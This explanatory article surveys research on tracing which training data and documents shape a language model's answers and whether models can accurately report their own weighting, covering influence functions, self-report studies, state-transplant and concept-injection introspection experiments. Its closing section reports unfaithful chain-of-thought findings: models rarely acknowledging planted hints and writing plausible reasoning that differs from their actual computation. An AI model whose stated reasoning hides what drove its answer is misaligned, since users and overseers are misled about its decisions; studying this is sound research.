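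|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.69 |
| 20 | 2% | 0.05 |
| 200 | 20% | 0.004 |
| 800 | 80% | 0.00025 |

The rare claim depends heavily on each of its two passages, while the common claim, which the model would state most often, hardly depends on any single passage. A ranked list of the common claim's sources would contain 800 entries with the same tiny score, and in practice estimation errors would determine their order.

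Such small effects would also be nearly impossible to verify, because retraining the same model with a different random seed can change its answers more than that. *LoRIF* (2026) checked its estimates by removing single passages from a set of 1,024 and retraining GPT-2 small. It needed 2,550 training runs to test 50 passages and average out the randomness.

The common claim does depend on its passages as a group. If the developer removed 700 of the 800, the claim would appear in 100 of the remaining 300 passages, and its probability would fall from 80 to 33 percent, a drop of 0.88 in log-probability. The individual effects of the 700 passages add up to only 0.18, because each is measured with all the other passages still in place. The near-identical coffee sources in the context caused the same problem for leave-one-out tests.

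*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) explains that standard influence functions miss interactions between a group's members because they score the group by adding up its members' scores. It proposes a formula that accounts for these interactions. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) warns that such sums can also hide differences within a group.

### Tracing groups of documents

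Questions about emphasis are often about groups of documents. A reader who wonders why a chatbot opens with the benefits of coffee would learn more from the combined effect of lifestyle websites or medical reviews than from the name of one article. The experiment that retrained Llama 2 on Chinese state media measured this kind of combined effect for a whole class of documents.

In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) traced the influence of a Wikipedia campaign by Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a volunteer group that made 125 edits adding sourced information about animal welfare to articles on subjects such as fast-food chains. The researchers paired 36 of the edited sections with other sections from the same articles, then used TrackStar to score each section's influence on Llama 3.1 8B's answers. For questions about animal welfare, edited sections made up 68 percent of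 the five highest-scoring sections, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. For other questions about the same companies and people, they made up 52 percent.

They then trained a smaller Llama model on 118 edited passages and 118 random passages from Wikipedia, and tracked each passage's influence throughout training. In all five runs, the ten most influential passages for questions about animal welfare all came from the campaign. The highest-ranked edits tended to include specific commitments and dates.

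The comparison shows that text about animal welfare helps a model predict other text about animal welfare, which is unsurprising. It doesn't show that the campaign's wording mattered, because the researchers didn't include animal welfare passages by other writers. They also measured only how well the models predicted text, not whether a chatbot's answers changed. The second experiment used only 236 passages, so it provides little evidence about the effect of 125 edits among billions of documents. Gnauck also belongs to the group that made the edits. The design would still be useful for studying emphasis if it included other writers' text on the same topic and compared the models' answers.

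Some researchers add up influence scores by type of document. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes how Matlin and Chakraborty did this to look for the sources of Olmo's social reasoning, such as its ability to interpret people's beliefs and emotions. The totals can suggest which types of document to investigate, but Matlin and Chakraborty's paper on steering pretraining cautions that adding up the scores of a group of documents doesn't give the group's effect.

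The result can also depend heavily on the text used to measure influence. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) sorted Pythia's training examples by subject and scored their influence on text about literature, science, computing and hobbies. The subjects that appeared most influential changed substantially with the kind of text. A study of coffee would therefore need to measure influence on the opening claim itself, since measuring it on general text about coffee could give a different result.

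Other methods can score groups directly. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) makes one copy of the model more likely to give an answer and another copy less likely, then compares how well the two copies predict the training data. This comparison works for a sentence, a document or a whole collection. *DebugLM* (2026) trains a model on examples tagged with the dataset they came from, so that the model can later output the tag for the dataset behind an answer. A developer has to add the tags before training, and the model could predict the wrong tag.

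The most direct test is to remove a whole group of documents from the training data and retrain the model. For the coffee question, a researcher could divide the relevant documents into medical reviews, news, lifestyle articles, forums and sellers' websites. The researcher could then train one small model on everything and five more that each leave out one group. Repeating this with three random seeds would take 18 runs. The researcher could ask every model the question hundreds of times and count how often each claim came first. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* used 270 retrained models of 67 million parameters to check its influence estimates for grammar. It also cites evidence that training data affects small and large models in related ways.

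The researcher would still have to choose the groups carefully. Matlin and colleagues point out that a broad category can contain documents with opposite effects. If half of the medical reviews led with the benefits of moderate drinking and half with the risks of heavy drinking, removing all of them might leave the answer unchanged, even though each half strongly influenced it.

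## Can a model say what it gave weight to?

Anyone can ask a chatbot what it gave weight to, while removing sources and retraining models take computing power and access that most users don't have. The chatbot's reply is a self-report, useful only if it matches the model's behaviour. To test this, researchers measure the weighting from the model's behaviour and compare it with the weighting the model reports in a separate conversation, where it can't use its earlier text to work out the answer.

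In an invented example, a researcher asks a chatbot the coffee question hundreds of times, limits each answer to 50 words, and counts how often each finding appears. The researcher then asks the chatbot, in new conversations, to rank the findings by importance.

| Finding | Share of short answers that include it | Measured rank | Stated rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate drinkers have the lowest risk | 95% | 1 | 1 |
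| Very heavy drinking may raise the risk | 60% | 2 | 3 |
| Moderate drinking looks safe for heart rhythm | 40% | 3 | 5 |
| Caffeine briefly raises blood pressure | 25% | 4 | 4 |
| Coffee may be risky with severe high blood pressure | 10% | 5 | 2 |

A rank correlation expresses the agreement as one number. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. With n findings, the formula is:

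rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n³ − n)

The squared differences are 0, 1, 4, 0 and 9, which add up to 14, so the correlation is 1 − 84/120 = 0.3. The chatbot ranks the finding about severe high blood pressure second but leaves it out of nine short answers in ten. A reader with that condition who relied on the stated ranking would wrongly expect a short answer to include the finding.

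Schuster and colleagues compared models' stated preferences between types of source with their actual preferences, and found that the two were opposite about a fifth of the time. Other researchers have compared stated and measured weights for the topics in a summary, the documents used to answer a yes-or-no question, and the attributes of a product.

### Topics in a summary

A model that shortens a text has to choose what to leave out. In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues (2025) used these choices to measure emphasis in 13 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral and OLMo families. The models summarised the same texts in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. The researchers assumed that a model drops the least important information first. The texts were 200 clinical trial abstracts,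 185 related-work sections from computational linguistics papers, 106 discussion sections from astrophysics papers and 90 meeting transcripts.

To compare summaries of different texts, the researchers needed topics that come up throughout a genre. They had GPT-4o write questions that the summaries typically answer, such as what treatment a trial tested, and merged questions with the same meaning. This left between 10 and 21 questions per genre. Llama 3.1 8B then found the answer to each question in the original text and split it into separate claims. Another model checked which of these claims each summary supported:

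score = claims in the answer that the summary supports / all claims in the answer

If an abstract contains four claims about side effects and the 50-word summary supports one, side effects score 0.25. The researchers averaged these scores over all the texts that answered the question.

Even the models' 10-word summaries of trials tended to cover the study's focus and the condition treated, while the study design and statistical significance mostly appeared in summaries of 100 words or more. Different models generally prioritized similar information, and models from the same family didn't consistently agree more than others. *What Matters to an LLM?* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also used summaries of controlled lengths and found consistent patterns of importance across models.

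Trienes and colleagues conclude that models don't simply prioritise information by how frequent it is in a genre. Only 40 percent of the trial abstracts covered biological markers and 26 percent covered adverse effects, but the summaries consistently included both topics when the abstracts mentioned them. The study measured frequency in the texts being summarised, so it doesn't test whether a topic's frequency in the pretraining data affects emphasis.

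The researchers then asked each model five times to rate the importance of every question from 1 to 5, shuffling the questions each time. The table shows how well the repeated ratings agreed with each other and with the 200-word summaries.

| Model | Agreement between repeated ratings | Agreement between ratings and summaries |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Mixtral | 0.54 | 0.37 |
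| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Average across models | 0.45 | 0.33 |

The priorities in the summaries were far more stable than the ratings. When the models summarised the texts again, the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.98 on average. However, summaries made by selecting text at random reached 0.92, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. Averaging each score over many texts evens out chance differences, and some information, such as the condition a trial treats, probably recurs so often in a text that almost any extract includes it.

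The instability of the ratings limits how well they can match anything else. Statisticians have a standard way to estimate what a correlation would be without this noise:

corrected correlation = measured correlation / √(stability of ratings × stability of summary scores)

For the average model, this gives 0.33 / √(0.45 × 0.98), or about 0.50, and for GPT-4o mini about 0.66. Asking a model several times and averaging its ratings would therefore probably improve the match, but a large gap would remain.

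Some of that gap may come from how the study measured importance. Trienes and colleagues compared the ratings with the 200-word summaries because these matched human ratings best. But the average trial abstract had only 290 words, so a 200-word summary doesn't have to leave much out, and the 10-word summaries might have given a different result. Some answers also take more words than others, so a model could rate a trial's statistics as important and still omit most of them because they take up too much space.

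Trienes and colleagues also asked 18 experts to rate the questions, including three physicians who rated those about trials. They converted the summary scores to the same scale of 1 to 5. Three of the questions about trials show how far the measures could differ.

| Question about a trial | Score in summaries | Model's rating | Physicians' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was the main outcome? | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
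| What were the significant statistical results? | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| What implications or recommendations did the study suggest? | 4.6 | 3.6 | 2.0 |

One physician explained the low rating for implications by writing that readers should work them out for themselves. A chatbot with the same habits would tend to repeat the advice at the end of a coffee study and leave out the figures it was based on.

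Overall, the summary scores correlated with the experts' ratings at only 0.24, hardly better than the 0.22 for randomly selected text. But the experts are an imperfect standard. Their agreement with each other ranged from 0.60 for meetings to 0.16 for astrophysics, and the researchers point out that people may not write summaries the way their ratings suggest. GPT-4o's ratings matched the experts' ratings (0.53) about as well as they matched its own summaries (0.50). A user who asks GPT-4o what matters in a trial may therefore get a sensible opinion, but that opinion won't reliably show what GPT-4o's summary left out.

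### Documents in a dispute

A search chatbot often has to combine several documents that disagree. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tests whether a model can identify which of these documents affected its answer most. It introduces GroupQA, a collection of 1,635 yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 web documents. Naphade searched Google for a positive and a negative statement of each question, took the most relevant paragraph from each page, and dropped any question without documents on both sides. The average question has about nine documents, split almost evenly between yes and no.

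For 200 of the questions, Naphade gave Llama 3.1 70B all the documents and asked which one "would be most impactful if removed", then ran a leave-one-out test on each document. The correct answer was the document whose removal changed the probability of "yes" the most, in either direction.

The model correctly named the most influential document 26 percent of the time, compared with about 11 percent for random guessing among nine documents. With 200 questions, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so the model did better than chance. Misreading the documents probably doesn't explain its errors, because the models in the study detected conflicts between the documents about 90 percent of the time and identified which side a document was on more than three-quarters of the time.

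Random guessing may be too easy a baseline. When the context contained one document on each side, Llama 3.1 70B was 3.5 percent more likely to keep its original answer if the document supporting that answer came first. If early documents tend to have more influence, always naming the first one could score above 11 percent without any knowledge of the model. The order effect is small, so it might explain only a little of the 26 percent, but Naphade doesn't report a comparison that would test this.

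Naphade also gave the models documents that all opposed their original answer. These were either different documents or several rewordings of one document. The table shows how often each model changed its answer.

| Model | Different documents | Rewordings of one document |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

With only one or two documents in the context, different documents changed Llama's answer more often than rewordings did. With more documents, the rewordings changed it more often. When the context already contained a document on each side, the rewordings lost much of this advantage with Llama, but not always with the smaller models.

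These results fit the earlier evidence that repeating a claim increases its influence, but near-copies also make the leave-one-out test a poor standard for judging self-reports. In the earlier example with three coffee sources, the test ranked the separate study C above both near-copies, A and B. It would therefore mark a model wrong for naming A, even though A and B together accounted for most of the claim's probability. To be marked right, the model would have to take into account that B could replace A. Web pages about a controversial question often repeat the same material, so some of Llama's wrong answers may have named documents from a group of near-copies that were influential together.

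The most influential document, which counted as the correct answer, may also often have had barely more influence than the next one. Naphade reports that the full set of documents changed Llama's probability of answering yes by 0.0074 on average. The figure may be wrong, since it is hard to reconcile with the finding that documents reversed the model's answer on 12.1 percent of questions, unless the model was almost undecided on those questions.

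Giving partial credit would help when two documents have nearly equal influence. Suppose removing the document the model names changes the probability by 0.009, and removing the most influential one changes it by 0.010. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a score of 0.9, while Naphade's method gives zero.

### Attributes in a choice

It is easier to check a self-report if the researchers know the weights because they put them into the model. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini by fine-tuning them, which means training a finished model further on a set of examples. The examples were choices by 100 characters, such as Macbeth choosing between condos. Every option had five attributes, and each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The character always chose the option with the higher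 score:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Each w is an attribute's weight, and each x is that attribute's value on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose there are only two attributes, and Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of 80 and floor area a weight of −40. A condo with values of 0.9 and 0.5 scores 72 − 20 = 52. One with values of 0.4 and 0.1 scores 32 − 4 = 28, so Macbeth chooses the first.

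The models saw 50 choices by each character but never the weights. Because the weights were random, Macbeth was as likely to prefer small condos as large ones, and common sense couldn't reveal which. The researchers then had the models make 50 new choices for each character and used logistic regression to work out which weights best explained them:

log(P(first option) / P(second option)) = b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + b₃d₃ + b₄d₄ + b₅d₅

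Each d is the difference between the two options on one attribute, and each b is the weight the model seems to give that attribute. These weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini, so the training had largely worked.

In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to consider a choice like Macbeth's and report how heavily they weighted each attribute, without saying which option they would choose. For each character, the researchers averaged ten reports and compared the average with the regression weights.

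To test whether models can learn to report more accurately, the researchers trained them on the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. In a third experiment, they tested preferences that the fine-tuning had not created. They had the models make 100 choices for each of 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. The table shows how well the reports correlated with the weights behind the choices.

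| Weights and training | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| New preferences, reported by the original models | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| New preferences, after fine-tuning on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| New preferences, after training in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Existing preferences, before training in reporting | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Existing preferences, after training in reporting | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Guessing can't explain the result in the second row, because the original models in the first row had as much information about Macbeth and condos but couldn't report the new weights. For comparison, Plunkett and colleagues cite about 0.80 as the highest correlation researchers have found between people's reported and actual weights.

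The last two rows matter most for ordinary chatbots, which aren't fine-tuned on random preferences. They show that practice in reporting helped models report preferences they already had. But guessing could help here, because these preferences weren't random. A model might assume that Valjean would want a cheap cereal, choose accordingly, and report a high weight on price for the same reason. Another model might guess that weight just as well, but the experiment didn't test this. The practice could also have taught the models to use the scale from −100 to 100 more sensibly.

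Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspected. Fine-tuning a model on Macbeth's choices might also have taught it to describe Macbeth's tastes correctly. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) say in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the experiment has strong controls against guessing, but that the models may be reporting stored knowledge rather than monitoring their choices as they make them.

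### The same test on newer models

The results depend heavily on the model. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment on five open-weight Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. All five learned to choose as the characters would, with correlations of about 0.9 between actual and intended weights. Only the largest showed signs of reporting its new preferences accurately.

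Even in the largest model, accurate reports appeared late. After 1,000 steps in a run with better training settings, the model's actual weights already had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended ones, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its actual weights. After 3,000 steps, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. The researchers never trained it to report anything. The reports of the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up negatively correlated with their actual weights, so these models tended to report the opposite of their actual preferences. The researchers offer only a speculative explanation for this.

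Atkinson and colleagues also tried 15 combinations of model size and training settings on Google's newer Gemma 4. Some runs of the 31-billion-parameter version produced both good choices and accurate reports, with correlations of at least 0.9 for the choices and 0.8 for the reports. In every other run with good choices, the reports correlated with the actual weights at 0.3 or less. Models that make equally good decisions can therefore differ in how accurate their reports are, and a user can't judge that accuracy from the decisions alone.

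The reports may improve if the model can reason before answering. When the researchers let the large Qwen3 model do this, its reports were fairly accurate throughout training, including early on, when the reports it gave without reasoning were poor. They tested this on only one training run.

This seems to be the only direct replication so far. There appears to be no comparable test of the largest commercial models of 2026. Larger Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models report better than smaller ones, but that doesn't guarantee that the commercial models report accurately.

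### Why the results differ

Trienes and colleagues conclude that introspection can't reveal a model's notion of importance, while Plunkett and colleagues conclude that models can describe their decision-making accurately. But both teams tested the same versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and found similar correlations. GPT-4o's were 0.50 for topics in summaries, 0.54 for new preferences and 0.46 for existing ones, and GPT-4o mini's were 0.56, 0.50 and 0.40. The summary study's average is lower, at 0.33, mainly because it includes weaker models. The comparison is rough because Plunkett and colleagues averaged ten reports, while Trienes and colleagues used single sets of ratings.

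A correlation of about 0.5 can sound either good or bad, so it helps to convert it into something more concrete. If both sets of weights follow a bell curve, the chance that a self-report puts two randomly chosen items in the right order is:

share of pairs in the right order = 1/2 + arcsin(correlation)/π

| Correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.33 | 61% |
| 0.54 | 68% |
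| 0.74 | 77% |

The weights in these studies don't follow a bell curve exactly, so the percentages are approximate. They suggest that even GPT-4o, after being trained to report its weights, would put nearly a quarter of pairs in the wrong order.

Similar correlations can also provide evidence of self-knowledge that differs greatly in strength. Anyone could guess that a summary of a trial will include the main outcome, so a model could reach a correlation of 0.50 without knowing anything about its own summaries. It couldn't guess Macbeth's weights this way, because they were random. This may not matter to a user who only wants an accurate report, but a guess is likely to fail when the model does something unusual.

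Llama probably did poorly on documents partly because of the kind of weight it had to report. An attribute weight stays the same from one choice to the next, so Macbeth's dislike of large condos applies to every condo. But a document's influence depends on what else is in the context. To name the most influential document, the model has to predict how it would answer with each one missing, which is harder. Llama 3.1 70B also did a little worse than the GPT-4o models at rating topics in summaries, so some of the difference may come from the model.

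The results for existing preferences are evidence against another possible explanation, that models report weights accurately only when fine-tuning has instilled them. Before any practice in reporting, GPT-4o reported its existing preferences nearly as well as the new ones, though common sense may have helped. Fine-tuning is also not enough for accurate reporting, since the smaller Qwen3 models learned their preferences the same way and reported them badly.

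The studies also differed in how good their standards of truth were. According to *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), regression weights show only that a model behaves as if a feature matters, without identifying the mechanism. In the Macbeth experiment, the researchers could at least check these weights against the ones they had used to create the examples. No such check exists for summaries. *The Sum of All Summaries* (2026), which measures importance in 16 genres of speech and writing, acknowledges that it assumes, without proving, that summaries are the right basis for measuring importance. When a model's ratings don't match its summaries, the ratings may be wrong, or the summaries may measure something other than importance.

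In the coffee example, the chatbot might rank the finding about severe high blood pressure second because it is vital for some readers, but omit it from most short answers because few people who ask have that condition. The ranking and the answers would then measure different things, and neither would be wrong. A researcher could avoid this ambiguity by asking the chatbot how often the finding would appear in a 50-word answer to the question, then comparing the reply with the 10 percent in the table.

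## How does a model produce an account of its own answer?

A chatbot that has just answered the coffee question could explain its answer in several ways. It could reread the conversation and look for a document that supports what it said. It could apply a general theory of what such answers are based on, and credit a large study because health advice usually comes from large studies. Or it could draw on a trace of its earlier computation that remains in its internal state. The first two methods would tell users only what they could work out themselves from the same text.

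The idea of a general theory comes from psychology. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't observe why they made a choice, so they name a cause that seems plausible. Their explanation can still be right if that cause happens to be the real one, so an accurate self-report doesn't by itself show how a model produced it. To find out, researchers have to change the model's internal state without changing the words in the conversation.

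### Editing the state behind the words

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, did this by editing the key-value cache. As a model reads a conversation, it stores a key vector and a value vector in this cache for each token in each layer, and uses them to retrieve information when it processes later tokens. These vectors depend on everything before the token, so the word "capital" in a question gets different vectors after a sentence about Paris than after a sentence about snow.

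The researchers started with 155 candidate facts, such as capitals, chemical symbols and book authors. For each fact, they wrote seven one-sentence documents, all with the same number of tokens, which let them copy vectors between conversations. They tested OLMo-3-7B, OLMo-3.1-32B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. Each model read a document, answered a question and had to name the source of its answer: "context" for the document or "knowledge" for what it had learned in training. The researchers instructed it to follow a relevant document even if the document contradicted what it had learned. The table shows the expected pattern for the question "What is the capital of France?"

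| Document | Answer | Reported source |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | Context |
| The capital of France is Tokyo. | Tokyo | Context |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Paris | Knowledge |
| Snow melted slowly on the hills. | Paris | Knowledge |

A model could produce this pattern by rereading the document. To test this, the researchers waited until a model had answered "Tokyo", deleted the document's vectors or replaced them with those of an irrelevant document, and then asked about the source. All four models still reported "context" every time, although they could quote the replacement document when asked. In the reverse test, a model first answered "Paris" from its own knowledge, and the researchers then inserted the document that says Paris is the capital. No model changed its report to "context".

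They then copied the vectors for the question and answer from one conversation into another. The model had answered "Paris" in both conversations, but it had read a supporting document in one and an irrelevant or neutral document in the other. After the copying, all four models reported the source from the other conversation in 100 percent of cases, in both directions. Copying vectors between conversations of the same type changed nothing. Because the document, question and answer stayed the same, the report must depend on something the model computed earlier. Rereading the document or checking "Paris" against the model's knowledge cannot fully explain it.

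The results were almost the same with paragraphs from Wikipedia. The models' reports followed the transplanted state in 97.2 to 100 percent of cases. When the researchers deleted or replaced a false paragraph, at least 98.4 percent of "context" reports stayed the same.

In the two smaller models, Afendulev and colleagues also found a direction that controls the report. They calculated it much as Lou and colleagues did, by comparing the average value vectors from conversations with supporting documents and conversations with irrelevant ones. When they added or subtracted it at triple strength after the answer, 98.9 to 100 percent of reports changed, compared with at most 1.1 percent for random directions of the same size.

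### What the trace may record

The figure of 100 percent from the transplants measures how closely the models' reports follow the stored state, not how often they are accurate, because Afendulev and colleagues kept only conversations in which the answer and the report already matched the expected pattern. Most conversations did. Although the models drew on their internal state, anyone who read the documents could have predicted every report that the researchers kept.

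It is also unclear whether the trace records that the model used the document or only that the document contained the answer. When the document gives Paris as the capital of France, the model reports "context", but it gives the same answer without that document. A leave-one-out test might therefore show that the document had very little causal influence. In the first coffee example, a chatbot with such a trace would credit the large cohort study even though the opening sentence of its answer hardly depended on that study, which would be another case of post-rationalization.

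Some of the results fit this interpretation. In three of the four models, transplanting only the question's vectors changed 75 to 100 percent of reports, while transplanting only the answer's vectors changed at most 3 percent. Much of the trace therefore existed before the model started writing the answer. Van Dort and Heuss found that citations similarly depended on the model's vector for a word in the question. But a model may select a source before it starts to write, so an early trace could still record which source it used.

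Another experiment does suggest that the direction is linked to which source the model uses. Afendulev and colleagues applied the same direction while the model read the question and answered, with instructions that favoured the source they were steering away from. Steering towards memory switched 71 percent of OLMo's answers and 51 percent of Qwen's, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". Steering towards the document switched 85 percent of OLMo's answers and 73 percent of Qwen's. Random directions switched at most 4.1 percent, except in the test of steering OLMo towards the document, where they switched 24 percent.

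The researchers tried to isolate the model's use of the document by keeping the false document and changing the instructions, so that the model followed the document in one conversation and its own knowledge in the other. Subtracting the resulting direction removed 77 percent of Qwen's "context" reports about true documents and 31 percent of OLMo's. Adding it hardly ever made Qwen wrongly report "context". But the model's answers also differed between the two conversations ("Tokyo" and "Paris"), so the direction could partly reflect the answer.

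A clearer test would use documents that all support the answer but influence it to different degrees. The researcher would measure each document's influence with a leave-one-out test, then check whether the model reports "context" more often when that influence is large. The models in this study also had only two sources to choose from. A search chatbot would have to identify which of nine documents it relied on, and Llama 3.1 70B did this poorly in Naphade's test.

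### Injected concepts

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested more generally whether Anthropic's Claude models can report on their internal states by injecting concepts into them. To represent "all caps", for instance, he recorded a model's internal activity on text in capital letters and subtracted its activity on ordinary text. He then told the model that he might inject a "thought", added the resulting vector to its activity, and asked whether it noticed anything. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. They often reported the injection before anything they had written could have given them a clue.

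In another test, Lindsey put an unsuitable word, such as "bread", into Claude's side of the conversation and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called it an accident. If Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into Claude's internal activity before that word, Claude tended to accept the word as intentional. This test is the closest to asking a chatbot where its answer came from, and Claude's reports again depended on its earlier internal state. A report can depend on that state and still be false, since Claude had never chosen the word it accepted as intentional.

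Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and warns that models may invent the details they add to a correct report. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that even when a model detects an injected concept, it has little information about what the concept is. They injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen detected 53.9 percent of injections and Llama 31.7 percent, and neither model reported an injection in 80 trials without one. But neither named the right concept more than 14 percent of the time at any layer. Of the wrong concepts Qwen named, 74.8 percent were "apple".

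If Qwen had partial access to the injected concept, its wrong guesses should have been related to that concept. Correct guesses also came later in the reply than wrong ones, perhaps because the injection took time to push the model's words towards the concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that models can detect that something is unusual and then make up what it is, and they compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their own behaviour.

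An injection might also make a model more likely to say yes to any question. At one of the settings where detection worked well, Qwen answered yes 16.3 percent of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered yes more often to the real question, so this tendency can't explain the whole effect at that setting, though it may at others.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) contains the best evidence against the simpler explanations. If detection depended on a single direction that makes the model say yes, injecting a vector and injecting its opposite couldn't both trigger it. The researchers tested this on Gemma 3 27B by injecting the difference between two concept vectors. When the model was good at detecting both concepts, the difference and its opposite both triggered detection 23.3 percent of the time.

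The ability also seems to come from post-training. Before post-training, Gemma reported an injection in 42.3 percent of trials without one, about as often as in trials with one. In OLMo-3.1-32B, false alarms fell to almost zero only after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Models may even detect injections that they don't report. Removing an internal direction associated with refusals raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and its false alarm rate from 0 to 7.3 percent.

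### What detection proves

Singh and colleagues accept that models can detect injections but question whether this is introspection. They argue that introspection in the strong sense requires the model to represent something about its own state, such as "my activity has been altered". A simple mechanism that responds to any unusual activity in the model would give the same answers in Lindsey's test.

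Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, without directly altering its internal activity. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported these trials as injections. This isn't clearly a mistake, because the only other option was that nothing had happened. But the models still couldn't tell these trials from real injections when "text manipulation" was one of the options. Singh and colleagues say this doesn't prove the models lack introspection. They also couldn't repeat the test on the Claude models Lindsey studied.

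Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, used a task that avoids yes-or-no answers. OLMo 3 32B read nine sentences while the researchers altered its internal activity on one of them, and it had to identify which one. The finished base model was right 89.6 percent of the time, compared with 11.1 percent for guessing. But a simple classifier that read the model's internal activity was right 98.3 percent of the time very early in pretraining, when the model's own answers were still at chance. A strong disturbance is so easy to detect that reporting it may require little self-knowledge. The model's accuracy also fell to 37.7 percent when the researchers made the change a few layers later.

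None of these tasks involves an ordinary answer. The influence of one article about coffee is probably a much weaker signal than an artificial disturbance several times larger than the model's normal activity.

### Self-knowledge and outside knowledge

Another way to test for introspection is to compare what a model knows about itself with what another model can learn about it. Lederman and Mahowald cite *Looking Inward* (2025), in which Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour and another to predict the first model's behaviour from examples. The first model's predictions were more accurate. Singh and colleagues reply that the first model might predict its behaviour by working out what it would answer and then describing that answer. Such predictions would be useful to someone asking which finding a chatbot would put first, but making them wouldn't require the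 chatbot to observe how it chooses.

Lederman and Mahowald also cite a 2025 paper by Song, Hu and Mahowald, *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, in which some smaller models showed no such advantage on other tasks.

Singh and colleagues re-examined a test involving documents and parametric knowledge. In the original test, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave models a false statement, such as "Rome is the capital of France". They measured how strongly a model's internal activity favoured the remembered answer and the document's answer, and sorted the measurements into three groups. The model then had to predict the group from examples. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the same task but showed it only two names, such as "France" and "Rome".

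| Model | Answer measured | Model's accuracy | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Remembered | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B | Document's | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Remembered | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Document's | 42% | 50% |

The classifier did at least as well without access to the model's activity on the full prompt. Singh and colleagues suspect that it relied on how common the names are, which would fit the earlier finding that models accept fewer false statements about well-known subjects. A model's success on this task is therefore no evidence that it can observe the conflict between its memory and a document.

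This objection doesn't apply to the transplant experiments, where the report changed while all the words stayed the same. Those experiments are better evidence that a report depends on internal state. But their design couldn't show whether a model can report its source more accurately than an outsider can.

### Visible reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. Users may read this reasoning as an explanation of the answer, so it works as a self-report even though it comes first. Researchers usually test it by asking a question with and without a planted hint. When the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

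The details of the test matter. In *CRoS* (2026), the researchers use hints that suggest wrong answers, choose only questions that the model gets right without a hint, and avoid multiple choice so that the model is unlikely to reach the hinted answer by luck. The score is:

acknowledgement rate = changed answers whose reasoning admits the hint's influence / all answers changed to the hinted one

According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models acknowledged their reliance on hints less than 20 percent of the time. At that rate, if a hint changed 40 answers, the reasoning would mention its influence in fewer than 8 of them.

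A model's internal activity may contain better evidence of how it reaches an answer than the reasoning it writes. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites work by Mirtaheri and Belkin, who used simple classifiers to read a model's internal activity before it had written any reasoning. The classifiers were as accurate at predicting whether the model would use a hint as a language model that read the full reasoning afterwards. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes a related result from Anthropic, whose researchers traced parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku's computation. In some cases, the model was given an answer and wrote plausible reasoning towards it, but that reasoning differed from the computation that produced its reply.

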